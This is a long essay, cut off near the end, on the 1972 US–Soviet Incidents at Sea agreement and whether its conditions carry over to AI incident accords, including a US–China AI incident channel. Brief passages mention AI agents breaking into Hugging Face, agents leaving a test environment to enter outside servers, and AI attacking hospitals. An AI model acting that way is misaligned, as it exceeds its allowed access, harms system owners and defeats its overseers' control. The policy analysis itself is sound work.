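# Why the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement Lasted, and Whether the Same Conditions Hold for AI Incident Accords

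## The 1972 agreement and the reasons given for its success

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas (INCSEA) in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It sets rules for how their warships and military aircraft must behave when they meet outside territorial waters, and it requires the two navies to meet for an annual review of each other's complaints. The agreement lasted through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tensions of the early 1980s. Russia took over the Soviet obligations when the Soviet Union broke up, and the two navies continued the reviews, with some gaps, long afterwards.

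The 1972 agreement has since drawn attention as a model for military AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes a similar agreement for military systems that act without direct human control. Governments would share information about these systems so that an accident did not lead to escalating retaliation. Whether such an agreement would last depends on why the original did, and researchers do not fully agree about that.

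### Close calls and a summit

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built a navy that could operate far from home, and American crews kept meeting it at close quarters. In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan while it was manoeuvring to stop them interfering with carrier operations. A year later a Soviet bomber made a low pass over the carrier USS Essex, turned to make another, and crashed into the sea, killing its whole crew. In *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (2003), Chai, a commander in Taiwan's navy, describes both cases and considers whether Taiwan and China could use an agreement like the 1972 one. His list of common incidents also includes mock attacks with guns and missile launchers, stray fire during exercises, and searchlights shone onto a ship's bridge.

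In such encounters, people could die in a collision, a minor collision could grow into a crisis between governments, or a captain could mistake a mock attack for a real one and open fire. The collision regulations (COLREGS), the international traffic rules that bind all ships, help with the first of these dangers but hardly with the others, since a captain can obey them while pointing his torpedo tubes at another ship. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), the standing instruction to American commanders, states that the regulations do not fully account for surveillance and that no internationally recognised rules cover aircraft that meet ships or other aircraft.

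The United States proposed talks in March 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists, or in April, according to the U.S. Navy. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Days later, during President Nixon's Moscow summit, Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, signed the agreement.

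The agreement requires ships to take steps to avoid collision and to stay out of the other side's formations. A ship shadowing another must keep a safe distance. Neither side may simulate attacks on the other's ships or aircraft, launch objects towards its ships or shine lights at their bridges. Ships manoeuvring near each other use agreed international signals and warn when submarines are exercising nearby. Pilots must approach with great caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side gives, as a rule, three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger shipping or aircraft. Complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals and are used in the annual review. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

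Specialists call this kind of arrangement a confidence-building measure, which is a step such as notification, communication or rules of conduct that lowers the risk of unintended war without limiting weapons. Horowitz, following the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, lists the four most common forms as information sharing and communication, inspections and observers, rules of the road for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. The 1972 agreement consists mostly of rules of the road, with substantial provisions for communication. It does not provide for inspectors or require either navy to give up ships or guns.

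### Fewer incidents, and some that went on

"Success" covers several claims about the agreement, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The first piece of evidence for the agreement's success is that dangerous incidents became rarer. There were more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s. Navy Secretary John Lehman reported about 40 potentially dangerous ones between June 1982 and June 1983, and he credited the agreement with the fall in collisions and near-collisions. Chai takes these figures from an earlier scholar, who took Lehman's from the *Washington Post*. The fall is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. "Serious" and "potentially dangerous" may not mean the same thing, nobody gives the total number of encounters, and Lehman ran one of the two navies he was praising. The Vietnam War, which had brought Soviet and American ships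 close together, was also over by 1982, so some of the drop might have come without any agreement.

The second claim, that the agreement lasted, is better supported, and the best evidence for it is an episode in which the agreement nearly lapsed. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the landing ship USS Harlan County was in the Barents Sea to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises. American officials alleged six Soviet violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed that month. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) reports that the chief of naval operations considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May, and that civilians at the Pentagon had already considered moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked them out of it, and the American delegation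 went to Moscow. He had argued that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and claim that the accord had to be renegotiated, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress for such violations.

Three years later Lehman described what the reviews achieved. When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets also objected to how American pilots joined up on their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. This account comes from one side, but Lehman was a hawkish secretary in a hawkish administration and had little reason to flatter the Soviet Navy.

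The later record is patchier. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. In February 2017 another passed within 200 yards of the USS Porter in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, called the passes of that spring "rare hiccups" in a 44-year accord. After the 2017 incidents, however, Moss, a historian at the U.S. Naval War College, argued in a piece for the U.S. Naval Institute that the text itself might need revision, and he mentioned that the regular meetings had stopped for several years at a time. *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime*, a University of Maryland paper, describes the agreement as largely successful after four decades, with deficiencies that need repair. The fiftieth anniversary came three months into Russia's full-scale invasion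 of Ukraine. Winkler expected no vodka toasts to mark it and granted that the war could justify withdrawing from such accords, but he thought the negotiators had built the agreement for times like these.

The third claim is that the agreement made accidental war less likely. That was its purpose, but nobody has measured the effect. No incident at sea started a war between the two countries before or after 1972, so counting wars can't show whether the agreement helped. Horowitz says in passing that it decreased the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly", but gives no estimate. His qualification is useful because he wants to copy the agreement. INCSEA is more notable for how long two hostile governments kept it up than for the size of its effect.

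### Who explains the success, and how

Chai and Horowitz both cite Sean Lynn-Jones's *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, published in *International Security* in 1985, when relations between the superpowers were poor. Chai draws on it for the catalogue of incidents, the numbers, and the detail that the Soviet negotiators were apparently pleased that the two sides could discuss incidents as "brothers at sea". Lynn-Jones's title describes the agreement as both successful and little noticed, and later writers treated the lack of attention as a cause of the success.

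Chai lists seven factors in the agreement's success, which fit imperfectly into five explanations: officers on both sides shared a professional culture, the agreement kept to a narrow technical scope, the parties enforced it themselves without inspection, politicians and the public paid it little attention, and both sides were equally exposed to harm if encounters went wrong.

| Chai's factor | His reasoning | Explanation it supports |
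|---|---|---|
| Mutual interest | Navies have few ships and each is valuable; neither side wanted to lose one in a collision or see an incident escalate | Equal exposure to harm |
| Simplicity | The rules reinforced existing law and were easy to turn into operating instructions | Narrow technical scope |
| Professionalism | Sailors and naval aviators negotiated the text and attend the reviews | Shared professional culture |
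| Preparation | Each side sends its complaints well ahead of the review, so the other has time to investigate | Enforcement by the parties |
| Lack of publicity | The agreement needed no Senate debate, and private meetings give nobody an audience for rhetoric | Little political attention |
| Verifiability and accountability | Incidents are visible, and photographs, charts and logs show who was at fault | Enforcement by the parties |
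| Common culture and terminology | Navies everywhere share customs, ceremonies and working vocabulary | Shared professional culture |

The forcing is clearest in the first two rows. Simple rules can still cover a great deal, and two navies can share an interest in avoiding collisions even when one has far more to lose. Chai attributes the mutual interest to the value of each ship. A critic of a similar agreement with China, in UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, points to the Soviets' blue-water fleet, which operated around the world as the American one did. Chai's explanation would give almost any two navies enough reason to keep such an agreement, while the critic's would apply to only a few pairs.

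The overlap between the published lists is weak confirmation, because the lists are closer to one opinion than to three. Chai compiled his from one that Winkler published in 1996 and one that the maritime specialist Mark Valencia presented in 2001, and those two match almost item for item. The lists also draw largely on people from the naval world, including a naval historian, a serving commander and a Navy secretary who gave testimony. One would expect sailors to conclude that sailors make better agreements than diplomats, though the conclusion may still be right.

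Winkler's seven factors included "hospitality" and Valencia's list included "atmospherics". Chai left both out and listed common culture instead. Hospitality may have helped, but the agreement did not need it, as events had already shown. In 1979 the visiting Soviet delegation toured New York and Newport. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans declined to arrange lavish outings, and took the 1981 delegation to the Smithsonian and a home-and-garden store in a Virginia shopping centre. The Soviet officers took offence at the change in 1980 and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Yet by Winkler's later account the talks of 1981, 1982 and 1983 were cordial, and the reviews continued.

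The sharpest disagreement is over verification, the arranged means, such as inspections, by which one side checks that the other complies. Chai counts verifiability among the causes of success but reports that the negotiators never discussed verification measures. Ross (2015) says the agreement relied on the self-control of ship commanders. Some of this disagreement is about wording. A near-miss between two warships is verifiable because there are witnesses on both bridges, usually with cameras, even though the governments arranged no means of verification. Chai and Ross can therefore both be right that the agreement had no inspectors. They still differ on whether captains were restrained by the prospect of seeing their manoeuvres on film at the next review or by their own sense of how an officer behaves. The answer determines how much would be lost in a setting where nobody can see who did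 what.

The cause of the incidents is also uncertain. Chai describes harassment at sea as a form of gunboat diplomacy, an "action language" that navies use to signal to foreign leaders, and also as a by-product of collecting intelligence. He adds that naval commanders, especially submarine captains, have unusual independence, and quotes the view that "peppery ship captains" cause the trouble. Two navies that meet once a year can do a lot to restrain such captains, but very little about harassment that a government has ordered. If the agreement worked because captains acting on their own caused most incidents in the 1970s, a larger share of ordered incidents would be enough to explain its weaker performance in 2016 and 2017, though no one has published the evidence that would show such a shift.

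Opinions also differ on the agreement's simplicity. Chai considers the 1972 text's general principles a strength but recommends more detailed articles for the Taiwan Strait, perhaps with minimum distances, because the two navies there have less experience of foreign encounters. Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, complained in 2016 that the text did not say how close was too close.

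### What made them sign and what made it last

During the talks, the Soviets wanted fixed distances for encounters, but the Americans refused, preferring general rules of conduct. Moss argues in his U.S. Naval Institute article that the agreement was possible only because Moscow gave way, on the promise that the two sides could return to the question. So the simplicity that later writers admire came at least partly from the need to agree on a text in time. This helps explain why the agreement was signed. It may also explain why it lasted, but that requires a separate argument.

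Several other reasons mainly explain why the agreement was signed, rather than why it lasted. The danger at sea was plain by 1968, but Moscow did not take up the American offer of talks for more than two years, so danger alone was not enough. By 1971 the two governments were pursuing détente, the deliberate easing of tension between the blocs, and wanted agreements to sign at a summit. The first round of talks took place in the same week that they announced Nixon's visit. Warner's report on the round had reached the president by 4 November, according to Sonnenfeldt's (1971) *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, written for the White House. A week later, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 140* (1971) went to the secretaries of state and defense and the director of central intelligence. It contained the president's order for a study of a second round aimed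 at a formal understanding. That round finished days before the summit, where the agreement was one of nearly a dozen signed.

The agreement does not seem to have been the work of naval officers alone. A civilian, Warner, led the American side, and the White House had set the goal and had a summit coming. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed of the talks, which took two sessions of nine days each, to naval staffs who had a practical discussion away from the political limelight. They no doubt did, and that may be why the talks went quickly, but political leaders already wanted an agreement.

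Almost none of this still applied in the spring of 1980. Détente was over, no summit was in prospect, and the question of distances was where the negotiators had left it. The agreement must have survived that spring because of conditions that had persisted since 1972, such as the danger of collision, or that had developed later. Cifrino's argument, which sent the delegation to Moscow, would have made no sense in 1971, because it relied on the value of a forum that did not yet exist and the trouble of renegotiating the agreement. Some of what made the agreement last therefore came from having it. This is encouraging for anyone drafting a similar accord, but it is also a warning, because a summit can produce a signature without any of the conditions that would keep the accord in force when relations are bad.

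### One case, several possible causes

The five explanations are hard to tell apart because all five conditions held more or less together during the Cold War: the officers shared a culture, the scope stayed narrow, the navies policed themselves, few outsiders paid attention, and both fleets had ships to lose. The agreement's survival would fit each explanation equally well even if only one were true. Writers also chose INCSEA because it had worked and then listed its features, so an accord that failed with the same features would never have come up. Testing the explanations requires looking for times and places where one of the conditions was missing.

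The nearest comparison is the period before 1972, when the two navies had no such agreement and had more than 100 serious incidents a year. American and Soviet officers had the same training and naval customs in 1967 as in 1973, and their ships were just as easy to sink. Shared culture and shared vulnerability were therefore not enough to produce restraint without an agreement. They could still have been necessary for the agreement to work, but that weaker claim is harder to test.

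Conditions also changed over the life of the agreement, which allows comparisons between years. Hospitality dropped off in 1980, but the reviews continued. Political attention to the Soviet Union rose sharply that same year, and again in 1983 when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. But these changes tended to happen together. When relations worsened, the dinners stopped, newspapers took more interest and provocations at sea increased, so a bad year seldom shows the effect of removing just one condition.

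The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* counts twelve NATO members with agreements of this type, from the United States in 1972 and Britain in 1986 to Turkey, which signed with Russia in 2004. Some of these countries, such as Portugal and Greece, had far smaller fleets than the Soviet Union, so in principle their agreements could test whether both sides have to be equally exposed to incidents. But all twelve agreements share the same partner, and the later ones followed the American precedent, so they are not independent cases. Without incident counts for each pair, the number of agreements shows only that the model was popular.

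The United States and China are a better contrast, since their navies have consulted on safety under a 1998 agreement with much less success. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot was lost.

Chai considered whether the conditions behind the 1972 agreement's success would hold in the Taiwan Strait. About once a week, he wrote, a Taiwanese transport carries supplies to the garrison on Kinmen, and its escort stops three to five nautical miles off the mainland port of Xiamen, inside waters where the high-seas rules of 1972 would not apply. Any agreement there would have to address sovereignty, which would draw in legislators, the press and the Communist Party. He also thought the two navies were too isolated from other navies to manage with general principles. By his reckoning, an agreement would have neither low publicity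 nor simplicity, and the navies would have limited professional experience. He concluded that an agreement was unlikely in the short term. None had been signed when he wrote, so his forecast doesn't show whether an accord lacking those conditions would have failed.

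## Two kinds of AI accord to which the model is applied

Writers on AI apply the 1972 model to two kinds of accord. The first sets rules for encounters between autonomous military vehicles, which is close to the subject of the original agreement. The second creates a channel for one government to warn another that an AI system has caused serious harm or is about to. The encounter rules are still a proposal, but the presidents of the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a warning channel between their countries.

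### Rules for machines that meet at sea and in the air

An uncrewed system is a ship, aircraft or submarine with nobody on board, steered either by a distant operator or by software. Both kinds look the same from outside. If an uncrewed American patrol boat turns across the bow of a Chinese frigate, the frigate's captain can't tell whether an admiral ordered the turn, an operator hundreds of miles away misjudged it, or the software misread the frigate's course. A captain in the 1960s had to guess at another captain's motives, but this captain also has to guess whether anyone intended the turn.

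Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre addressed this problem in a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They proposed an autonomous incidents agreement, mainly for systems at sea and in the air, to reduce doubt about whether a person had intended what a machine did. They also suggested that states mark their autonomous systems as such and agree on areas where none would operate. Horowitz put forward a later version of the incidents agreement in 2026.

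In 2023, Lauren Kahn took up the idea of an AI incidents accord in *Foreign Affairs*, as a way to keep autonomous weapons from accidentally starting a conflict. That March, a Russian fighter had collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the Americans had to bring the drone down. The Reaper had a remote pilot, so Washington knew what its aircraft had been doing. The owner of an autonomous aircraft might have to reconstruct its actions from logs before making or answering a complaint.

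By 2026 the proposal had moved some way from its model. Horowitz now describes the agreement as a forum where states would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning, meaning software that works from patterns in data rather than rules a programmer wrote. It could build on the existing US–China talks about maritime incidents as well as on the 1972 agreement. The forum is closer to the 1972 agreement's annual review than to its rules of the road. It has no such rules, so sending a drone too close to a destroyer would not break it.

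The scope has also shifted. A drone that follows a fixed route without machine learning would fall outside his description, though it can hit a ship just as easily. A crewed aircraft that uses machine learning for targeting would presumably fall inside it. This distinction makes little sense for the frigate's captain, who can see only how the other craft moves. It makes more sense if the aim is for governments to learn about each other's software.

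Horowitz's theory of military technology helps explain why to start with information. He argues that a new technology often passes through a period of hype, in which users think it works better than it does and stop looking for its errors, a habit called automation bias. Later the error can reverse, and people distrust a system that has become reliable. His main concern is nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he trusted his own judgement over the system's. An autonomous patrol boat has no officer aboard who could overrule its system in this way.

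If Horowitz is right, encounter rules would be most useful in the first years of deployment, when militaries trust their machines too much. In those years they also have the least experience on which to base rules. The negotiators of 1972 could draw on several hundred serious incidents and knew which manoeuvres frightened people. A forum could help states gather similar knowledge about autonomous systems, if they are willing to describe their own accidents to a rival. Horowitz claims only that it would help lower the risk.

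Thomas Shugart, also writing for CNAS, proposed in 2024 that the United States and China approach an agreement in three steps: a unilateral declaration, a small change to their existing rules for encounters between their forces, and then a fuller agreement. This is a slower route than the one Washington and Moscow took, since they negotiated a whole text in two short rounds with a summit approaching. However, Washington could make a declaration without waiting for Beijing, and editing an existing text is easier than opening a negotiation on a new one. The proposal also has weaknesses. A declaration restrains only the side that makes it, and the middle step depends on rules that have done less to keep American and Chinese forces apart than the 1972 agreement did for the Americans and the Soviets.

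These proposals differ from a more familiar approach to military AI, in which states sign general principles. Horowitz counts the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed, as a confidence-building measure already in place. But a state can endorse principles without ever discussing a particular near-miss with an adversary, and both the 1972 agreement and its proposed successors depend on such discussions.

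### The channel that Washington and Beijing announced

The US–China incident channel came out of trade talks rather than naval ones, and commentators compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

Officials from the two governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because of how Washington had staffed it. The naval reviews under the 1972 agreement, by comparison, continued through three changes of president in their first decade.

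Talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would start discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that by late September Bessent was still describing this as something future discussions could address, along with AI agents that nobody can control. An alert system for AI incidents moved faster. Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, the subject most likely to make it fail.

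Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That is why both governments soon spoke of a "next" round. Xi was by then in Washington on a state visit, and the outcomes were announced as he left.

A White House fact sheet announced that the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet as saying the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The countries had also agreed to establish a channel for incidents. Beijing's version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), likewise includes a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next round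 in November and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

The agreement between the two accounts has some value, since governments often describe the same summit differently, but each side gave the channel only about one sentence. The 1972 agreement specified which signals a captain should use and what not to point at another ship, whereas the announcements of September 2026 don't specify when an official should use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

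It was also unclear who would be at either end of the AI channel. Bessent's department had led for the Americans. On the Chinese side, the Commerce Ministry announced the September talks, but a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was ready to continue exchanges through the intergovernmental dialogue. The summit produced a separate promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports this from a Chinese statement that gave few details. Rules on autonomous ships and aircraft would fit more naturally in a memorandum of that kind than in the AI channel.

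Specialists who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA made somewhat different guesses about the missing parts. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Recent cases include the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems.

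Under Triolo's trigger, officials might use the channel often, and the two sides would get used to each other. Under Chan's, it could go unused for years and then have to work the first time. Triolo also said that before setting any threshold, each government needs a domestic system that requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can't pass on reports it hasn't received.

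### What November produced

On 10 November, in a New York speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent described the dialogue as a guard against shared risks and a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. Including testing practice went further than the "risks and benefits" agenda of September. Seven weeks after the summit, though, he still spoke of the direct line for warnings about serious incidents only as something that Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

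Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. According to the official Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. That account does not mention the incident channel, and the agreement it records is for an action plan on the relationship as a whole. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted just after the meeting that the White House had not yet published its own account.

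The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November, after his return, that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes a sentence in which he applied this to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The first phrase would cover an autonomous boat's decision to turn. The second would cover the launch of an attack but not routine patrols, where most encounters happen. Even the second would go beyond the Lima statement of 2024, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. However, there is no text or matching statement from Beijing, so the claim rests on Bessent's account of a conversation.

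Whether the promised round of the dialogue took place depends on what counts as one. The Korea Times took the White House's deadline to mean the leaders' own meeting, and if so, the two sides met the deadline. But ABC News reported that they had scheduled a dialogue specifically on AI for November, which sounds like a session for officials. Press coverage up to late November describes no such session, no list of topics discussed and no opening of the channel. Officials may have met without announcing it, as they did in September, when China's Commerce Ministry made the talks public only afterwards.

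Expectations had been low. VOA's specialists thought that a first exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would count as success, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspected that the September summit had already achieved nearly as much as the relationship allowed. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead although the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls again three days earlier, to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. On his return, Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards and, in the same remarks, that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

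In late November 2026, then, the channel was a commitment by two leaders. Its position resembled that of the 1972 agreement at some point before the second round of talks, when the White House had decided it wanted a formal understanding but the staffs had not yet written one. It did not yet resemble the agreement that survived 1980. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but the Geneva talks ended when the people in charge changed.

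### Two designs from IAPS

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has made the most detailed suggestions for what the channel should contain. Karson Elmgren is an author of both of its proposals, which differ in size.

After the May summit, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposed the smaller accord, a dedicated line for urgent notices between the United States and China. It argues for including only these two because they lead in advanced AI and more parties would bring more agendas. The channel would be voluntary and would carry only technical facts about what had happened. The two governments would formally recognise it and keep it in use between emergencies through regular exchanges, so that the people at each end knew the procedure. Civilian agencies would run it, because governments often cut military contacts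 first when relations sour. A three-tier framework would set when each side uses the channel and how it works in each case.

They argue for a new line partly because of the old ones' failings. The Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two defence ministries, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. An AI system attacking hospitals or power stations in several countries would continue its attack during that time. The officials who answered would probably also be unable to judge a technical report, and the two governments have no shared definitions to rely on.

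Elmgren and Koh write that a key concern in Washington would be that China might seek concessions in return for taking part, as they say it has with earlier mechanisms. They argue that neither government will use the channel as leverage if both believe they need it about equally. They see signs of this in the alarm that Anthropic's Mythos model caused in both capitals and in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The channel that Bessent proposed in September is a harder test of their argument than they could have foreseen in the spring, because it developed within trade negotiations, whose purpose is to exchange concessions. Keeping chip controls out of the proposal helped, but either side could still bring them back in.

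The larger design is a standing institution. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a regular dialogue in which the two sides would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely exchange information about risks and domestic rules, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and hold consultations and reviews after an incident. A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, whose members would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The two sides would introduce the arrangement in phases.

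They model the structure of their plan on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), the 1998 agreement between the American and Chinese militaries. They would also use the MMCA, along with other defence channels, for military AI in the physical world, so their plan could cover the sort of encounter Horowitz and Shugart have in mind. They conclude from precedent that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it. That may be true, but sustaining a dialogue is not the same as preventing incidents, and the two countries' aircraft collided near Hainan when the MMCA was three years old.

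The two designs differ in a way that matters for the comparison with 1972. Elmgren and Koh would keep arguments about attribution, meaning who caused an incident, out of the channel and send clear cases of attack by a state to other mechanisms. Godek and Elmgren include a review after the event, which is much closer to the yearly meeting where the American and Soviet navies largely argued about who had done what. A channel that carries only facts is easier to agree on, but it gives neither side a regular occasion to object to the other's conduct.

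### Seeing an incident and hearing about one

When a Soviet destroyer cut across an American carrier's path, both navies knew about it within seconds, and each had its own photographs. The same would be true of most encounters between autonomous ships or aircraft, though less so under water. The governments would still have to find out why the machine had behaved as it did, but both would already know that something had happened, so the aggrieved one could raise it whether or not the other wanted to talk.

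A failure inside an AI company reaches the other government by a much longer route. If a California developer's agents leave their test environment and enter outside servers, some in China, someone at the company has to notice, and the company has to tell Washington. Officials there then have to decide that the matter is serious and that Beijing should know. The warning would reveal that an American company had lost control of its system, and might reveal a good deal about what the system can do. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how it protected sensitive information, and he must have had this kind of information in mind. If anyone along the way decides to keep quiet, the Chinese operators may find strange traffic on their servers without knowing its source, or find nothing.

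The two accords also deal with different kinds of behaviour. Much of what the 1972 agreement forbids was deliberate, such as mock attacks and shining lights at a ship's bridge, so keeping the agreement meant giving up some useful ways of harassing the enemy. The channel, at least as Elmgren and Koh design it, is for accidents, thefts and misuse by third parties that neither government wanted. It requires no restraint, because a government can keep every promise in it without changing how any laboratory trains or tests its models, as long as it speaks up when something goes wrong.

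Under the 1972 agreement's rule on advance notice of dangerous actions, each navy does have to tell the other something it might not know. This is the closest naval equivalent of an incident warning, but the resemblance is limited. A navy that announces a missile test is describing a plan for a date it has chosen, whereas a government that reports a runaway AI system is admitting a failure while still dealing with it, before it knows how bad the failure is.

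## Shared professional culture

David Winkler, a historian who spent ten years as an American naval officer, argues that the 1972 agreement worked because it let sailors deal with sailors. *Cold War at Sea*, his doctoral dissertation on the confrontation from 1945 to 1989, concludes that the navy-to-navy channel did more to change how the two fleets behaved than conventional diplomacy did.

Diplomats had already tried to prevent such incidents. Between 1945 and 1960, air encounters killed more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators, according to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII?* (2018), a review of one of Winkler's later books. The governments exchanged notes and took complaints to the United Nations and the International Court of Justice, but the Soviet Union rejected the court's jurisdiction and could veto censure in the Security Council. Protests over incidents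 at sea were no more effective. When a Soviet destroyer collided with the USS Walker in May 1967, Washington complained immediately to the Soviet chargé d'affaires, but another Soviet destroyer hit the Walker the next day.

After 1972 the two navies had their own channel. A paper by Winkler in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996) gives examples of how they treated it. When the American delegation landed in Moscow in October 1971, its hosts promised that it would avoid the usual hindrances because the navy would be in charge. The Soviets sent many of the same people to the reviews year after year. After the Korean airliner disaster of 1983, Soviet vessels interfered with the salvage work but stopped when the Americans warned them to "cut it out". Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, who attended many of the reviews, recalled that the Soviets discussed their conduct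 very openly at the next one.

The comparison with diplomacy is somewhat unfair because the navies had an easier problem. Neither government needed its destroyers to collide with the other's. Many of the early air incidents, by contrast, began with American surveillance flights that sometimes entered Soviet airspace. Washington wanted the intelligence and Moscow wanted the flights to stop, which left diplomats little to settle. Those incidents declined once American reconnaissance satellites were working.

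### From training to a credible complaint

Winkler's argument implies a chain of steps that begins with training. Officers in every navy learn how long a large ship takes to turn or stop, and that a carrier recovering aircraft can't easily swerve. They also use many of the same signals. In May 1972, a Soviet captain in the Mediterranean noticed that the flag on a nearby American warship had changed position, asked about it by flashing light, and thanked the American captain for his answer.

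This training gives officers a common idea of what is unsafe. The 1972 agreement could tell captains to keep a safe distance without giving the specific number a lawyer might want, because its drafters expected captains to have a fairly good idea of what it meant.

This shared idea of safety makes complaints credible. A delegate who has commanded a ship can judge from a chart and some photographs whether the other captain had room to turn away. The officer across the table knows this, so a weak excuse will not help him much. That officer can also admit that a captain handled his ship badly without conceding anything on political disputes such as Afghanistan. Afterwards he returns to a service that can issue new instructions, and some of the delegates might have to apply the agreement at sea themselves.

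### The same officers in the 1960s

Yet officers who shared this culture also carried out the harassment. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, chief of naval operations when the two sides negotiated the agreement, described the encounters as "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". He had played it himself in 1962, against a Soviet frigate in the Baltic, while commanding the USS Dewey. Shared seamanship doesn't require a captain to give way in such a game, and it may make him more confident that he can win.

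Chai also lists naval culture among the causes of incidents. Navies value peacetime contact with a potential enemy, which armies and air forces seldom get, and provocative encounters help them persuade politicians and the public that they need more ships. So the culture that Chai credits with making the reviews cordial also gave officers reasons to create the incidents under review.

The two navies still shared this professional culture in February 1988, but it did not prevent Soviet warships from ramming the USS Yorktown and USS Caron. The American ships had sailed into Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to demonstrate a right of passage, and the two governments wanted opposite things. The rules in disputed waters were also unclear because the agreement covered only the high seas, according to a review published by Air University, the US Air Force's educational institution.

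Shared professional culture also played a smaller part than one might expect when the agreement came closest to failing. In 1980 the head of the US Navy was among those who considered postponing the annual review, and a legal adviser made the argument that saved it. Diplomats, not sailors, arranged the original talks. Georgi Korniyenko, a Soviet foreign ministry official, told an American diplomat that Moscow accepted the American offer.

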